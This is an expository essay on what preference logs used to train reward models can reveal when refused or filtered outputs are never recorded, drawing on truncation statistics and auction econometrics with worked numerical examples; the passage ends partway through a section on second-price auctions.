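# Identifying preference distributions when refused outputs are never recorded, with results from auction econometrics

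## What does it mean to identify preferences from accepted outputs?

Preference data are records of people's choices between a language model's outputs. A person sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each answer to a prompt a number, the reward, which is higher for answers people tend to choose. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

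When a model declines to answer or a filter blocks its output, the dataset often has no row for that answer and no sign that one is missing. In econometrics, *identification* concerns what we could learn from an unlimited amount of a given kind of data. Auction economists have studied a similar gap in their data for decades, because bids below a seller's reserve price often go unrecorded.

A *candidate output* is one that the model produces, or would produce, before any refusal or filter acts. N is the number of candidates per prompt. The *refusal share*, α, is the fraction of candidates that the model or filter refuses. An *accepted-only log* contains comparisons of accepted outputs and no record of refused ones.

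### Pairwise comparisons and the reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Given a prompt about who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. The log contains the prompt, both answers and the choice, but no score for either answer, so anyone who wants the rewards has to infer them.

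The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y' for the two outputs, and r for the reward. Then

P(y beats y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose y has a reward of 2.4 and y' a reward of 1.3. The difference is 1.1 and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so y wins about three comparisons in four. Rewards of 102.4 and 101.3 give the same probability. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward, and the zero of the scale is a convention. The choice of zero doesn't affect how two answers rank, but it matters for refusals. An *acceptance threshold* is the level of reward, or of some other score, below which a candidate is refused, and a level of reward has no meaning until someone fixes the zero.

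The pair in the log may also be all that remains of a larger set of outputs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses pipelines in which the model generates N candidates, a human or another model picks the best, and that candidate becomes the preferred output in a pair.

### Identification and estimation

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of how econometricians use the word "identification", uses θ for what we want to know and φ for everything that unlimited data of the available type would reveal. If φ and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value of θ, then θ is *point identified*. If two different values of θ are compatible with the same φ, they are *observationally equivalent*, and more data of the same type will never separate them.

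Identification comes before estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose y beats y' with probability 0.75. If 100 people compare them, the observed share will typically miss 0.75 by about 4 percentage points, and with 10,000 people by about 0.4. More data does not fix an identification failure. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) gives a case where choices depend on the reward difference multiplied by the annotator's attention. A difference of 1.1 at full attention and one of 2.2 at half attention both produce a probability of 0.75, however many labels are collected.

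θ is *set identified* when the data narrow it to a set of values without singling one out. Lewbel's example is a household budget. Suppose the data show only that people spend 30% of their budget on food on average, and we want to know the average share for clothing. Shares cannot be negative and must sum to one, so the clothing share is between 0% and 70%. Every value in that range, whether 10% or 60%, fits the data equally well.

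Papers differ in what they call "not identified." Qi (2025), in *Identification in Auctions with Truncated Transaction Prices*, uses the term for cases where infinitely many values fit the data, and has a separate label for cases where finitely many do. By Lewbel's definition, the clothing share is set identified even though infinitely many values fit. In what follows, set identification has Lewbel's broader sense.

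### Truncation and censoring

Statisticians distinguish two ways for cases to go missing, which *Robust Estimation of Loss Models for Truncated and Censored Severity Data* (Poudyal and Brazauskas, 2022) defines for insurance claims. Under *truncation*, cases outside some range are missing and nobody has recorded how many there were. Under *censoring*, their values are unknown but their number is recorded. For example, an insurance policy with a deductible pays nothing on small losses, so an analyst who buys payment records from a data vendor sees only losses above the deductible. That sample is truncated. The insurer has the same records plus the number of policies that paid nothing, so its sample is censored.

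Truncation problems can look quite unlike insurance. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Function* (2026) lists among them the question of how many words Shakespeare knew. The words he knew but never used are missing from the data.

A little algebra shows how much the count is worth. Let F(v) be the share of all candidate outputs with reward at or below v, and suppose that the filter refuses everything below a threshold t, so that the refusal share is α = F(t). Suppose, generously, that we could read off the reward of every accepted output. The accepted outputs would then show us

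G(v) = (F(v) − α) / (1 − α), for v at or above t,

and would not show us α. Say half of the accepted outputs have a reward above 1.7. If the filter refused nothing, half of all candidates are that good. If it refused 40%, the figure is 30%, and if it refused 90%, it is 5%. All three worlds produce the same truncated data. Once someone records how many candidates the filter refused, α is known, and F(v) = α + (1 − α)G(v) follows for every v above the threshold.

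A count of refused outputs gives the share of the distribution that is missing, but not the shape of the missing part. If outputs with reward below 1 are refused, and 40% of candidates are refused, the share of candidates with reward below 0 could be anything from 0% to 40%. Preference data are also harder to work with than insurance data, because an insurer records the size of each loss, while a preference log records only which output won.

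Accurate estimation is sometimes possible despite truncation. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression in which a case goes unrecorded whenever its outcome falls outside a certain set. The paper's algorithm can estimate the coefficients to any desired precision even if 99% of the cases are missing. It needs conditions on the inputs, Gaussian noise, and a way to check whether any given value would have been recorded. I think the result depends mainly on the Gaussian assumption, because if we know the noise follows a bell curve, we can infer the hidden part of the curve from the visible part. The paper describes censored regression as the easier setting, but in its version the inputs of the hidden cases stay on record. The equivalent for a preference log would be keeping the text of the refused prompts,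 which is much more information than a count of refusals.

### Three things one might want to know

"Learning people's preferences" can refer to several quantities, and a log may identify one while leaving another wide open.

The most modest target is the probability that one given output beats another for a given prompt, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls the conditional preference distribution. If y wins 75 of every 100 comparisons with y', that probability is 0.75, and we can calculate it without a reward model. But the data define it only for pairs that people compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that comparisons likewise identify rewards only over the range of outputs they cover. A fitted reward model will still return a number for a refused output, but that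 number depends on assumptions about how reward varies with text, which we cannot test with the log.

A second target is the distribution of reward over candidate outputs, which is the F of the previous section. A developer might want to know how often the unfiltered model would write something very good or very bad. The counterpart in auctions is the distribution of bidders' values. Knowing every preference among accepted outputs would not reveal F, because those preferences contain no information about how many candidates fell below the threshold.

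The third is the distribution of tastes over people. Suppose again that y beats y' 75% of the time. Everyone may mildly prefer y and pick it three times in four, or three quarters of people may always pick y and the rest always pick y'. With one anonymous vote per person, the two populations are observationally equivalent. Rawat makes the related point that pooling labels from many people yields a single score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how the fitting procedure weights their disagreements, rather than a neutral "human preference".

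"Latent preference distribution" could mean either the spread of reward over outputs or the spread of tastes over people, so each use of the phrase needs a qualifier. We can ask separately whether each distribution is identified. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026), which concerns a different kind of measurement problem, states the general rule that a quantity is identified if every model compatible with the data gives it the same value, even when those models differ in everything else.

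### Ten prompts, three logs

How much a log can identify depends on what its keeper chose to write down. Three logs cover the main possibilities.

- Log 1 contains only pairs with both outputs accepted, along with the human's choice.
- Log 2 adds *one-sided pairs*, in which exactly one of the two candidates was accepted. It keeps the accepted output and a mark that the other was refused, with no human choice and no refused text.
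- Log 3 adds the *all-refused count*, the number of prompts for which every candidate was refused.

This example uses ten invented prompts with two candidates each, A and B, and a filter that refuses any candidate with a reward below 1. The table shows the rewards to help the reader, but none of the logs records them.

| Prompt | Reward of A | Reward of B | Log 1 | Log 2 | Log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
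| 1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | A and B compared | A and B compared | A and B compared |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | nothing | A only | A only |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | nothing | nothing | counted |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.9 | A and B compared | A and B compared | A and B compared |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | nothing | B only | B only |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | A and B compared | A and B compared | A and B compared |
| 7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | nothing | nothing | counted |
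| 8 | 2.7 | 0.9 | nothing | A only | A only |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | A and B compared | A and B compared | A and B compared |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.4 | nothing | B only | B only |

The filter refused 8 of the 20 candidates, or 40%. Someone with only log 1 sees four ordinary comparisons and can't tell that anything was refused. With log 2, they see eight prompts, with four refusals among 16 candidates, and would estimate a refusal rate of 25%. Log 3 adds the count of missing prompts, which is 2 (prompts 3 and 7). All four of those prompts' candidates were refused, and including them gives the correct rate of 40%.

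Log 2 gives a better estimate of the refusal rate than 25% under the extra assumption that the filter refuses every candidate independently with the same probability α. Both candidates then survive with probability (1 − α)², and exactly one survives with probability 2α(1 − α), so the ratio of the first to the second is (1 − α)/2α. In log 2 this ratio is 4 to 4, which gives an α of one third. If the true probability is 40%, the gap between it and one third is estimation error, and more prompts would close it.

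The assumption matters a lot, however. Suppose that half of all prompts never trigger a refusal, while on the other half the filter refuses each candidate with probability 0.8. The overall refusal share is still 40%. With unlimited data, 52% of prompts would have both candidates accepted and 16% would have one, and the same formula would return an α of about 13%. No quantity of log 2 data would correct that. Log 3 would still give 40%, because it counts the missing prompts directly. (This is elementary algebra, worked out for the example, and not a published result about preference data.)

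The three kinds of prompt correspond to a small example of Qi's with three auctions of two bidders each. Both bidders value the item above the reserve price in one auction, only one does in another, and neither does in the third. In auctions too, a single count can determine whether a distribution is identified. Qi shows that in one common type of auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, the distribution is not identified without the number of no-sale auctions but is point identified with it.

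*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for estimating treatment effects in a similar way to holding the prompts fixed and changing only the record. It simulates a world once and shows it to each method in several versions that differ only in which variables are visible. Four of the versions point-identify the same effect, but the ranking of the methods varies substantially from one version to another. So a log that identifies a target in principle may still be a poor basis for estimating it.

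Richer records help with some targets more than others. The all-refused count gives information about the distribution of reward over outputs, but not, by itself, about the distribution of tastes over people. None of the three logs contains a human judgment about a refused output. If two groups of annotators agree on prompts 1, 4, 6 and 9 but would disagree sharply about the refused answers, all three logs look the same whatever the sizes of the groups.

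The kind of threshold also matters. In the simplest case, it is a level of reward that the analyst knows. It may instead be a fixed level that the analyst does not know, or a *refusal policy*, the learned or written rule by which a model or filter declines to give an output. Such a rule may depend on the topic of a prompt and ignore reward. If a filter with a known threshold of 1 removed B on prompt 2, we know that B's reward is below 1, and hence below A's. If a topic rule removed B, we learn nothing about its reward, and B may have been the better answer.

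The central question is which targets can be identified from a given log under a given kind of threshold. Auction theorists have proved theorems that answer a version of this question for bids. No published paper appears to extend those theorems to preference data, so the answers for model outputs must be derived separately.

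## What do pairwise comparisons reveal when no output is missing?

When no filter acts, α is zero and any candidate output can appear in a comparison. Even then, several targets cannot be identified, however many votes people cast. A complete log is the benchmark for judging refusals, because refusals can only prevent us from identifying targets that the complete log would have identified.

### Two given outputs

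The probability that one output beats another requires the fewest assumptions. Pukdee and colleagues define their conditional preference distribution directly from frequencies. Let P(x, y, y') be the share of records in which the prompt is x, y wins and y' loses. Then

P(y beats y' | x) = P(x, y, y') / (P(x, y, y') + P(x, y', y)).

If annotators never compared the two outputs, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Such gaps are normal even without refusals, because a prompt with 100 candidates has 4,950 pairs and annotators will see few of them.

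A Bradley-Terry reward model fills in preferences for pairs that were never compared by assuming that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, then A must beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a reward function can exactly reproduce the conditional preference distribution if and only if the odds for every compared pair equal h(x,y)/h(x,y') for some positive function h. The reward is then the logarithm of h.

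A developer can guarantee that Bradley-Terry fits the data perfectly by drawing winners from one generator and losers, independently, from another. The reward of y is then the log of the ratio of y's probability under the first generator to its probability under the second. This reward describes the two generators, so it reflects human preferences only if the developer chose them well.

Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups rank three outputs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function fits all three majorities. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry training then finds the reward function with the closest fit. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between probability distributions, and weights each pair by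 how often it appears in the data.

The weights can change the fit substantially. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If A and C are almost never compared, the best fit puts A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although two thirds of people prefer C. The weights don't affect the predictions for compared pairs if Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Otherwise, the fitted reward depends partly on how often each pair is compared, which refusals can change.

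### Reward over outputs

Choices depend only on differences in reward, and every comparison is between outputs for the same prompt. We can therefore add a different constant to each prompt's rewards without changing any choice probability, so the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary for each prompt.

In the ten invented prompts from earlier, answers A and B had rewards of 2.4 and 1.3 on prompt 1, and 0.6 and −0.5 on prompt 3. Both gaps are 1.1, so A beats B about 75% of the time on either prompt. A filter with a threshold of 1 would accept both answers to prompt 1 and refuse both answers to prompt 3. Yet the comparisons on the two prompts would look the same, even with every answer shown and unlimited votes.

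Even when no output is missing, pairwise comparisons limit what we can learn about F, the distribution of reward over candidate outputs. Within a prompt, a connected set of comparisons identifies the differences between rewards, and so the shape of the distribution up to a shift. The votes don't determine how the distributions for different prompts are positioned relative to each other. If two prompts each have two outputs whose rewards differ by 1, the rewards could be 0 and 1 for both prompts, or 0 and 1 for one and 10 and 11 for the other.

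A fitted reward model still puts all prompts on one scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that most items in RLHF data are unique prompt-response pairs, so developers estimate the parameters of a shared function instead of a separate reward for each item. The same paper warns that rewards are meaningfully comparable only between items, or features of items, that are connected by similar comparisons in the training data. For instance, if reward is a weighted sum of features, a feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in every comparison, so the comparisons don't determine its weight.

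The number of candidates per prompt matters too. Imagine one model whose outputs have a reward of 0 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise, and another whose outputs have a reward of 3 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Suppose that so many people vote on each pair that we know every gap exactly. With two random candidates per prompt, both models produce a gap of 3 on 18% of prompts and no gap on the rest. We can't tell the mostly mediocre model from the mostly good one. With three candidates, the mostly mediocre model produces one standout above two equals on 24% of prompts, and two good outputs above a poor one on only 3%. The mostly good model reverses those figures. (The example is simple arithmetic, and assumes that the two possible rewards are the same distance apart on every prompt.)

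All of this assumes the logistic curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops that assumption and lets the probability that y beats y' be L(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where L is an unknown increasing curve. A win rate of 75% then corresponds to some gap g, but we no longer know that g is 1.1. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and L is strictly increasing, then both gaps equal g and the gap between A and C is 2g. The win rate of A over C therefore still gives the height of the curve at 2g.

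When the curve is unknown, comparisons generally determine only the order of reward differences. Kallus shows that chains of comparisons can determine the rewards themselves, up to a separate shift for each prompt and one positive scale factor shared by all prompts. The proof needs at least three outputs per prompt. It also requires that, for every gap u within the model's range and every sufficiently small gap v, some prompt has three outputs whose rewards are spaced by u and v, with all three pairs occurring in the data. The gap between the first and third outputs is then u + v, and any remaining transformation must preserve such sums, so it must be linear.

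For Kallus's purpose, training a language model, the shape of the curve matters, but its shift and scale don't once the developer has fixed how far the trained model may drift from the original. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per run, Kallus tested direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO did well when the true curve was logistic and got worse as the curve moved away from that shape, while the best of Kallus's own methods performed well throughout. An analyst estimating a refusal threshold, however, needs the shift and the scale.

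*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each output a Gaussian reward with its own mean and standard deviation. Pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify these values, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same factor leaves all win rates unchanged. To identify them, the paper adds two yes-or-no labels per output, which record whether its quality exceeds each of two fixed anchors. Suppose the anchors are at 0 and 1, and an output exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time. Its mean must be 1, because half of a Gaussian lies above its mean. Its standard deviation must also be 1, because 84% of a Gaussian lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean. The result relies on the Gaussian shape and on anchors that mean the same thing on every prompt.

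### Tastes over people

The calculations so far left out or averaged over differences between people. To study these differences, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, write a person's reward as β·ψ(x,y), where ψ lists features of an output, such as its relevance and style, and β lists the weights the person gives them. The target is the distribution of β over the population. Each person votes once, anonymously, and the number of people is unlimited.

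Their proof that pairs cannot identify this distribution takes one line. Let half the population have weights β and the other half −β, and let d be the difference in features between y and y'. The share of votes for y is

½σ(β·d) + ½σ(−β·d) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The answer is 50% for every pair of outputs and every β. A population split between people who love long answers and people who hate them produces the same votes as one in which nobody cares about length.

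The problem arises even when opposing groups are not perfectly balanced. Suppose 60% of people like long answers and 40% like short ones, equally strongly. In a second population, 20% like long answers just as much, 40% like a formal style, and 40% dislike it equally strongly. The two style groups cancel, together contributing 40% of the total vote to any output, and the remaining 20% match the first population's surplus of people who like long answers. If u is how much someone who likes long answers prefers y to the alternative, both populations give y a vote share of 0.4 + 0.2σ(u). No amount of pairwise data can therefore distinguish the first population, which disagrees about length, from the second, which disagrees about style.

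In *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, Gautier and Kitamura (2009) show that, in general, binary choices can identify how much more common each taste b is than its opposite −b, but not how common the two are together. To identify the full distribution, they require that all tastes lie within one half of the space of possible tastes, that features range over their whole space, and that tastes be independent of features. The first condition holds, for example, if everyone dislikes higher prices, and it might hold for preference data if everyone prefers accurate answers to inaccurate ones. The second rules out features that are bounded or come in discrete steps, and looks harder to meet with text. Even when all three conditions hold, small errors in the estimated vote shares can produce large errors in the estimated distribution, so Gautier and Kitamura have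 to smooth their estimates.

### The average taste

When people disagree, many developers would settle for knowing which output has the higher average reward across the population. The published results on whether pairwise comparisons reveal this look contradictory at first.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous pairs cannot identify even the ranking of outputs by average reward once there are two outputs and two types of user. An example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows why. Suppose 70% of people value an option at 1, 30% value it at −10, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The option's average value is −2.3, but it wins 51% of the vote because the 30% can do no more than vote against it every time, however strongly they feel.

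*The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Bajari, Fox and colleagues, 2009), however, finds that choices between two options identify the mean of β and the other odd moments, such as the average of β³. The even moments, and therefore the variance, remain unknown. The argument uses options that differ very little. The logistic curve has a slope of ¼ at zero, so for a tiny difference d the vote share is about ½ + ¼·(mean of β)·d. Each person's β affects the vote share in proportion to its size, because the options are too similar for anyone to be certain to vote one way.

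We can check this on the 70/30 population by diluting the option to a hundredth of its effect, so that people value it at 0.01 or −0.10. It then wins 49.4% of the vote, and the majority vote agrees with the average. So the two results differ in what they assume about the options. Shirali and colleagues allow a fixed list of outputs with unrelated rewards, which nobody can dilute. Bajari and colleagues assume that reward is linear in known features, that those features vary continuously around zero, and that the noise in people's choices follows the logistic curve exactly. It's unclear how often text meets these conditions. The approach also needs a lot of data, since it would take about 30,000 votes just to put 49.4% two standard errors below 50%.

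Aouad and colleagues instead assume that individual tastes are distributed symmetrically around their mean, and prove that the output with the higher average reward then wins a majority in every pair. This result covers the normal distributions that economists usually assume for tastes, but not the 70/30 population. The paper's estimator therefore fits the direction of each majority and ignores its size. In simulations with "digital twins" of real people, where symmetry was not guaranteed, its results differed from the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for the standard method.

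According to Shirali and colleagues, with enough data, standard Bradley-Terry fitting ranks outputs by their Borda count rather than their average reward. An output's Borda count is the chance that it beats a random alternative from the dataset, so the ranking depends on how often each alternative appears there. In one of their examples, two equally large groups give rewards of 6 and 3 to the first output, 1 and 9 to the second, and 4 and 4 to the third. Raising the third output's share of the samples from 2% to 4% moves the top rank from the second output to the first, even though no one's preferences change. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. For 306 of them, changing how often each answer option appears could alter the ranking.

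*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that a developer who can weight each person's labels separately on each comparison could steer the fit to any weighted average of people's tastes. This requires knowing who cast each vote, so it can't be done with anonymous votes.

### Choosing among three

With a third option, a population with polarised tastes produces different data from an indifferent one. Suppose people choose between one distinctive output and two plain ones that everyone values at 0. If nobody cares about the distinctive feature, the distinctive output wins a third of the votes. In the population split equally between β and −β, with β = 2, people who like the feature choose that output 79% of the time and people who dislike it choose it 6% of the time, for an average of 43%. The two groups no longer cancel out because those who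 dislike the feature divide their votes between the two plain outputs.

Bajari and colleagues turn this into a theorem. With two options, the second derivative of the choice probability is zero at the point where all options are equal, as are all the other even derivatives. Those derivatives are what would identify the even moments of β. With three or more options, none of the derivatives is zero, and the analyst can recover the moments of β one after another. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to preference data, where one choice per person among three outputs is enough. In their version it has four conditions, in addition to linear reward and logistic noise:

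- Features vary over some open region that includes zero. The region can be tiny, and Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, the published version of the economics paper, stress that local variation is enough.
- Tastes are independent of features, so people with different tastes see the same mix of outputs.
- The moments of β don't grow too fast (the Carleman condition). Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
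- People choose among at least three options.

The condition on features excludes purely discrete ones, such as whether an answer contains a citation. Bajari and colleagues noted in 2009 that nobody had studied the discrete case. Independence is plausible when a developer assigns prompts to annotators at random, but much less so for a public chatbot, where people write their own prompts and lawyers, for example, may differ from other users in both their questions and their tastes.

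Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice. The researchers' method sorts people into types and trains a model for each type. For the two opposed personalities, the best model predicted choices with 52% and 55% accuracy when trained on pairs, and 58% for both when trained on three-way choices. For the third personality, accuracy fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%. Three-way choices therefore helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but left most of the gap to the models trained with true labels.

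Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They use a probit model, which treats a random person's rewards for n outputs as a draw from a joint normal distribution. The distribution has a mean for each output and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how tastes for different outputs vary together. If people who like one output tend to like another, we can use Σ to predict someone's future choices from their past ones.

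Pairwise comparisons cannot identify the covariance matrix Σ. The probability that output i beats output j depends only on the mean difference in their rewards divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If all means are equal, each output in a pair wins half the time, whatever Σ is. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any three or more outputs, and any given means and covariances, infinitely many other combinations produce the same pairwise probabilities.

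Best-of-three choices do identify both. Suppose A and A' are near-duplicates, B is different, and all three have the same mean reward. Every pairwise vote then splits 50/50. If people's rewards for the three outputs are independent, each output wins a third of the three-way votes. If people value A and A' almost identically, B wins about half and A and A' share the rest.

The proof works with three outputs at a time. The share of people who rank the outputs i, j, k in that order equals the share who prefer j to k minus the share who choose j from all three. This gives the probabilities of all six rankings. Each probability is the share of a two-dimensional bell curve that lies in one of six wedges of the plane, and only one bell curve fits all six. The proof then uses the outputs that different triples share to put all the triples on a common scale.

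The theorem requires normally distributed rewards, a nondegenerate covariance matrix and a normalisation. The normalisation is needed because adding the same amount to all of a person's rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes a choice. The result for finite data also requires each ranking of each triple to have at least some probability γ. The sample size it shows to be sufficient grows with the square of the number of outputs, which is close to the best possible, but also with 1/γ to the power of 24. Since γ can't exceed one sixth, that factor alone is at least 4.7 billion billion. Far fewer choices may be enough in practice, but the bound is no useful guide to how many.

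### What a 50/50 split can mean

Even for a single pair of outputs, the vote share leaves open why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider annotators who may prefer y, prefer y', or have no preference either way. Most interfaces force a choice, and the paper assumes that annotators without a preference then toss a fair coin. A 50/50 result has at least three explanations. Everyone may be answering at random, half the people may firmly prefer each output, or nobody may have a preference that they would state if the form allowed them to abstain. (Abstention here means that a person declines to choose, which is separate from a model's refusal to answer.)

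Two extra records tell the three cases apart.

| What lies behind the 50/50 split | Same person asked twice | Option to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | gives a different answer half the time | nobody abstains |
| Lasting disagreement | always repeats the answer | nobody abstains |
| Hidden abstention | gives a different answer half the time | everybody abstains |

Repeated labels separate lasting disagreement from noise and hidden abstention, but not those two from each other. An abstain option reveals hidden abstention, though noise and lasting disagreement still can't be told apart. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two kinds of data together identify all three quantities in their model: the net preference for y, the amount of lasting disagreement and the share of abstentions.

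In mixed cases, a preference for y scores +1, a preference for y' scores −1 and no preference scores 0. Let m be the average score, a the share of answers with no preference, and τ the variance between people in their personal average scores. If people with no preference toss a coin when forced to vote, y wins a share (1 + m)/2 of the votes, which identifies m. But a could be anywhere from 0 to 1 − |m| and, for a given a, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 1 − a − m². When y wins 75% of the votes, for example, m is 0.5, so up to half the answers could be coin tosses.

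Repeated labels identify τ because a person's lasting taste affects both of their answers, while the noise in each answer is independent. The value of τ is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. For example, if different people disagree 50% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 25% of the time, τ is 0.5.

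Two answers per person still don't identify the full distribution of tastes. A τ of 0.5 with a 50/50 vote could mean that half the people have firm and evenly divided views while the other half answer at random. It could also mean that everyone leans one way or the other and follows their leaning 85% of the time. Shirali and colleagues similarly use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, and they treat the result as an approximate correction to DPO.

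With many varied comparisons from the same person, we could in principle recover that person's β. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this takes at least as many independent comparisons as there are features, and a realistic reward model could have thousands. Their equation also uses the person's choice probability on each pair, which a single vote doesn't reveal.

The assumptions behind repeated labels and abstention may not hold. An annotator who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes noise look like lasting disagreement. Annotators may also abstain to save effort when the form makes it easy. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data that satisfied their assumptions. On that data, a rule that used only forced votes did little better than chance at distinguishing the three kinds of disagreement. Only a rule that also used both repeated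 labels and abstentions distinguished them reliably.

### Out of reach before any refusal

Of the three targets, only the conditional preference distribution is point identified without a model of choice, and only for pairs that people compare. Refusals can seriously limit what is identified, because every pair that includes a refused output is missing from the data.

Even when every output is in the log, pairwise comparisons only partly identify the distribution of reward over candidate outputs. Under Bradley-Terry, with enough connected comparisons, they identify the distribution's shape within each prompt but not its level. If the choice curve is unknown, the overall scale is unknown too. A developer therefore cannot learn from pairwise votes what share of all outputs has a reward below 1.

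The distribution of tastes across people is the hardest thing to identify from pairwise comparisons. One anonymous vote per person on a pair can identify the average taste under strong conditions on the features, but not how widely tastes vary around it. This limit applies even when no output is missing, so it can be attributed to a model's refusals only if the log also contains three-way choices or several labels per person. Refusals can still distort the estimated average, and they can remove the variation in features that the theorems establishing identification require.

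## How are bidders' values recovered when low bids are never recorded?

Auction records usually contain prices, but economists want to know what the items were worth to the bidders. A seller who knew the distribution of those values could choose a better minimum price, and a regulator could use it to predict how a merger between two bidders would affect revenue. But people who value an item below the minimum price have no reason to bid, so the record contains no bids from them. Whether economists can still recover the distribution depends on the auction format and on whether the dataset includes a few other facts.

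### Formats, values and reserve prices

In a *first-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Caltech's *Lecture notes* on auctions also describe two formats in which the price changes during bidding. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains, who pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it. In the standard model, an ascending auction is equivalent to a second-price auction, and a Dutch auction is equivalent to a first-price auction.

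That model assumes *independent private values*. Each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, and bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution, F, where F(v) is the share of bidders who value the item at v or less. The model excludes cases like an oil field, which is worth about the same to every company, though each has different information about it.

A *reserve price*, R, is the lowest price the seller will accept. *Potential bidders* are all the people interested in the item, and *active bidders* are those who bid. When the reserve is public, the active bidders are those whose values are at least R. For auctions, N is the number of potential bidders, and α = F(R) is the share of them who don't bid because their values are below R. If a second-price auction has only one active bidder, that bidder pays R.

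In Qi's example of three auctions with two potential bidders each, the reserve is 2.5.

| Auction | Bids without a reserve | Bids with the reserve | First-price sale | Second-price sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | none | no sale | no sale |

The reserve screens out three of the six bidders. An analyst who receives only completed sales sees two auctions and three active bidders. (In a real first-price auction, the remaining bidders would also change their bids in response to the reserve. The example ignores this, but Qi's theorems take it into account.)

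### A known reserve and an unknown share

The truncation formula for refused outputs also describes the values of active bidders:

F(v | v ≥ R) = (F(v) − α) / (1 − α), for v at or above R.

As with refusals, we need α to recover F from this formula.

Knowing the reserve, R, doesn't give us α. Qi points out that the analyst can read R off the data as the lowest sale price in a large sample, but R is an amount of money and α is a share of people. Suppose the reserve is $50. If the values of all potential bidders are spread evenly from $0 to $100, the reserve screens out half of them. If they are spread evenly from $40 to $100, it screens out one sixth. In both cases, the values of the active bidders are spread evenly from $50 to $100.

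Even knowing α would leave the distribution of values below R unknown. Athey and Haile (2001), in *Identification of Standard Auction Models*, say that no auction can reveal anything about that part of the distribution unless we assume a formula for its shape (a parametric assumption). According to Hu and Shum (2007), in *Estimating First-Price Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders*, a 1995 study of French eggplant auctions by Laffont, Ossard and Vuong picked the number of potential bidders that made a parametric model fit best. The answer then depends on the assumed formula, much as truncated regression depends on Gaussian noise.

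The results below assume no formula. They can recover at most α and the part of F above the reserve.

### Second-price auctions and the pile of sales at the reserve

In a second-price auction, bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them, because their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. The sale price is therefore the second-highest value if at least two bidders are active, and the reserve price R if only one is. Many sales at exactly R suggest that the reserve screens out many bidders.

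Qi turns this into a proof for auctions with a fixed and known N. The share of sales at exactly R is

N(1 − α)α^(N−1) / (1 − α^N).

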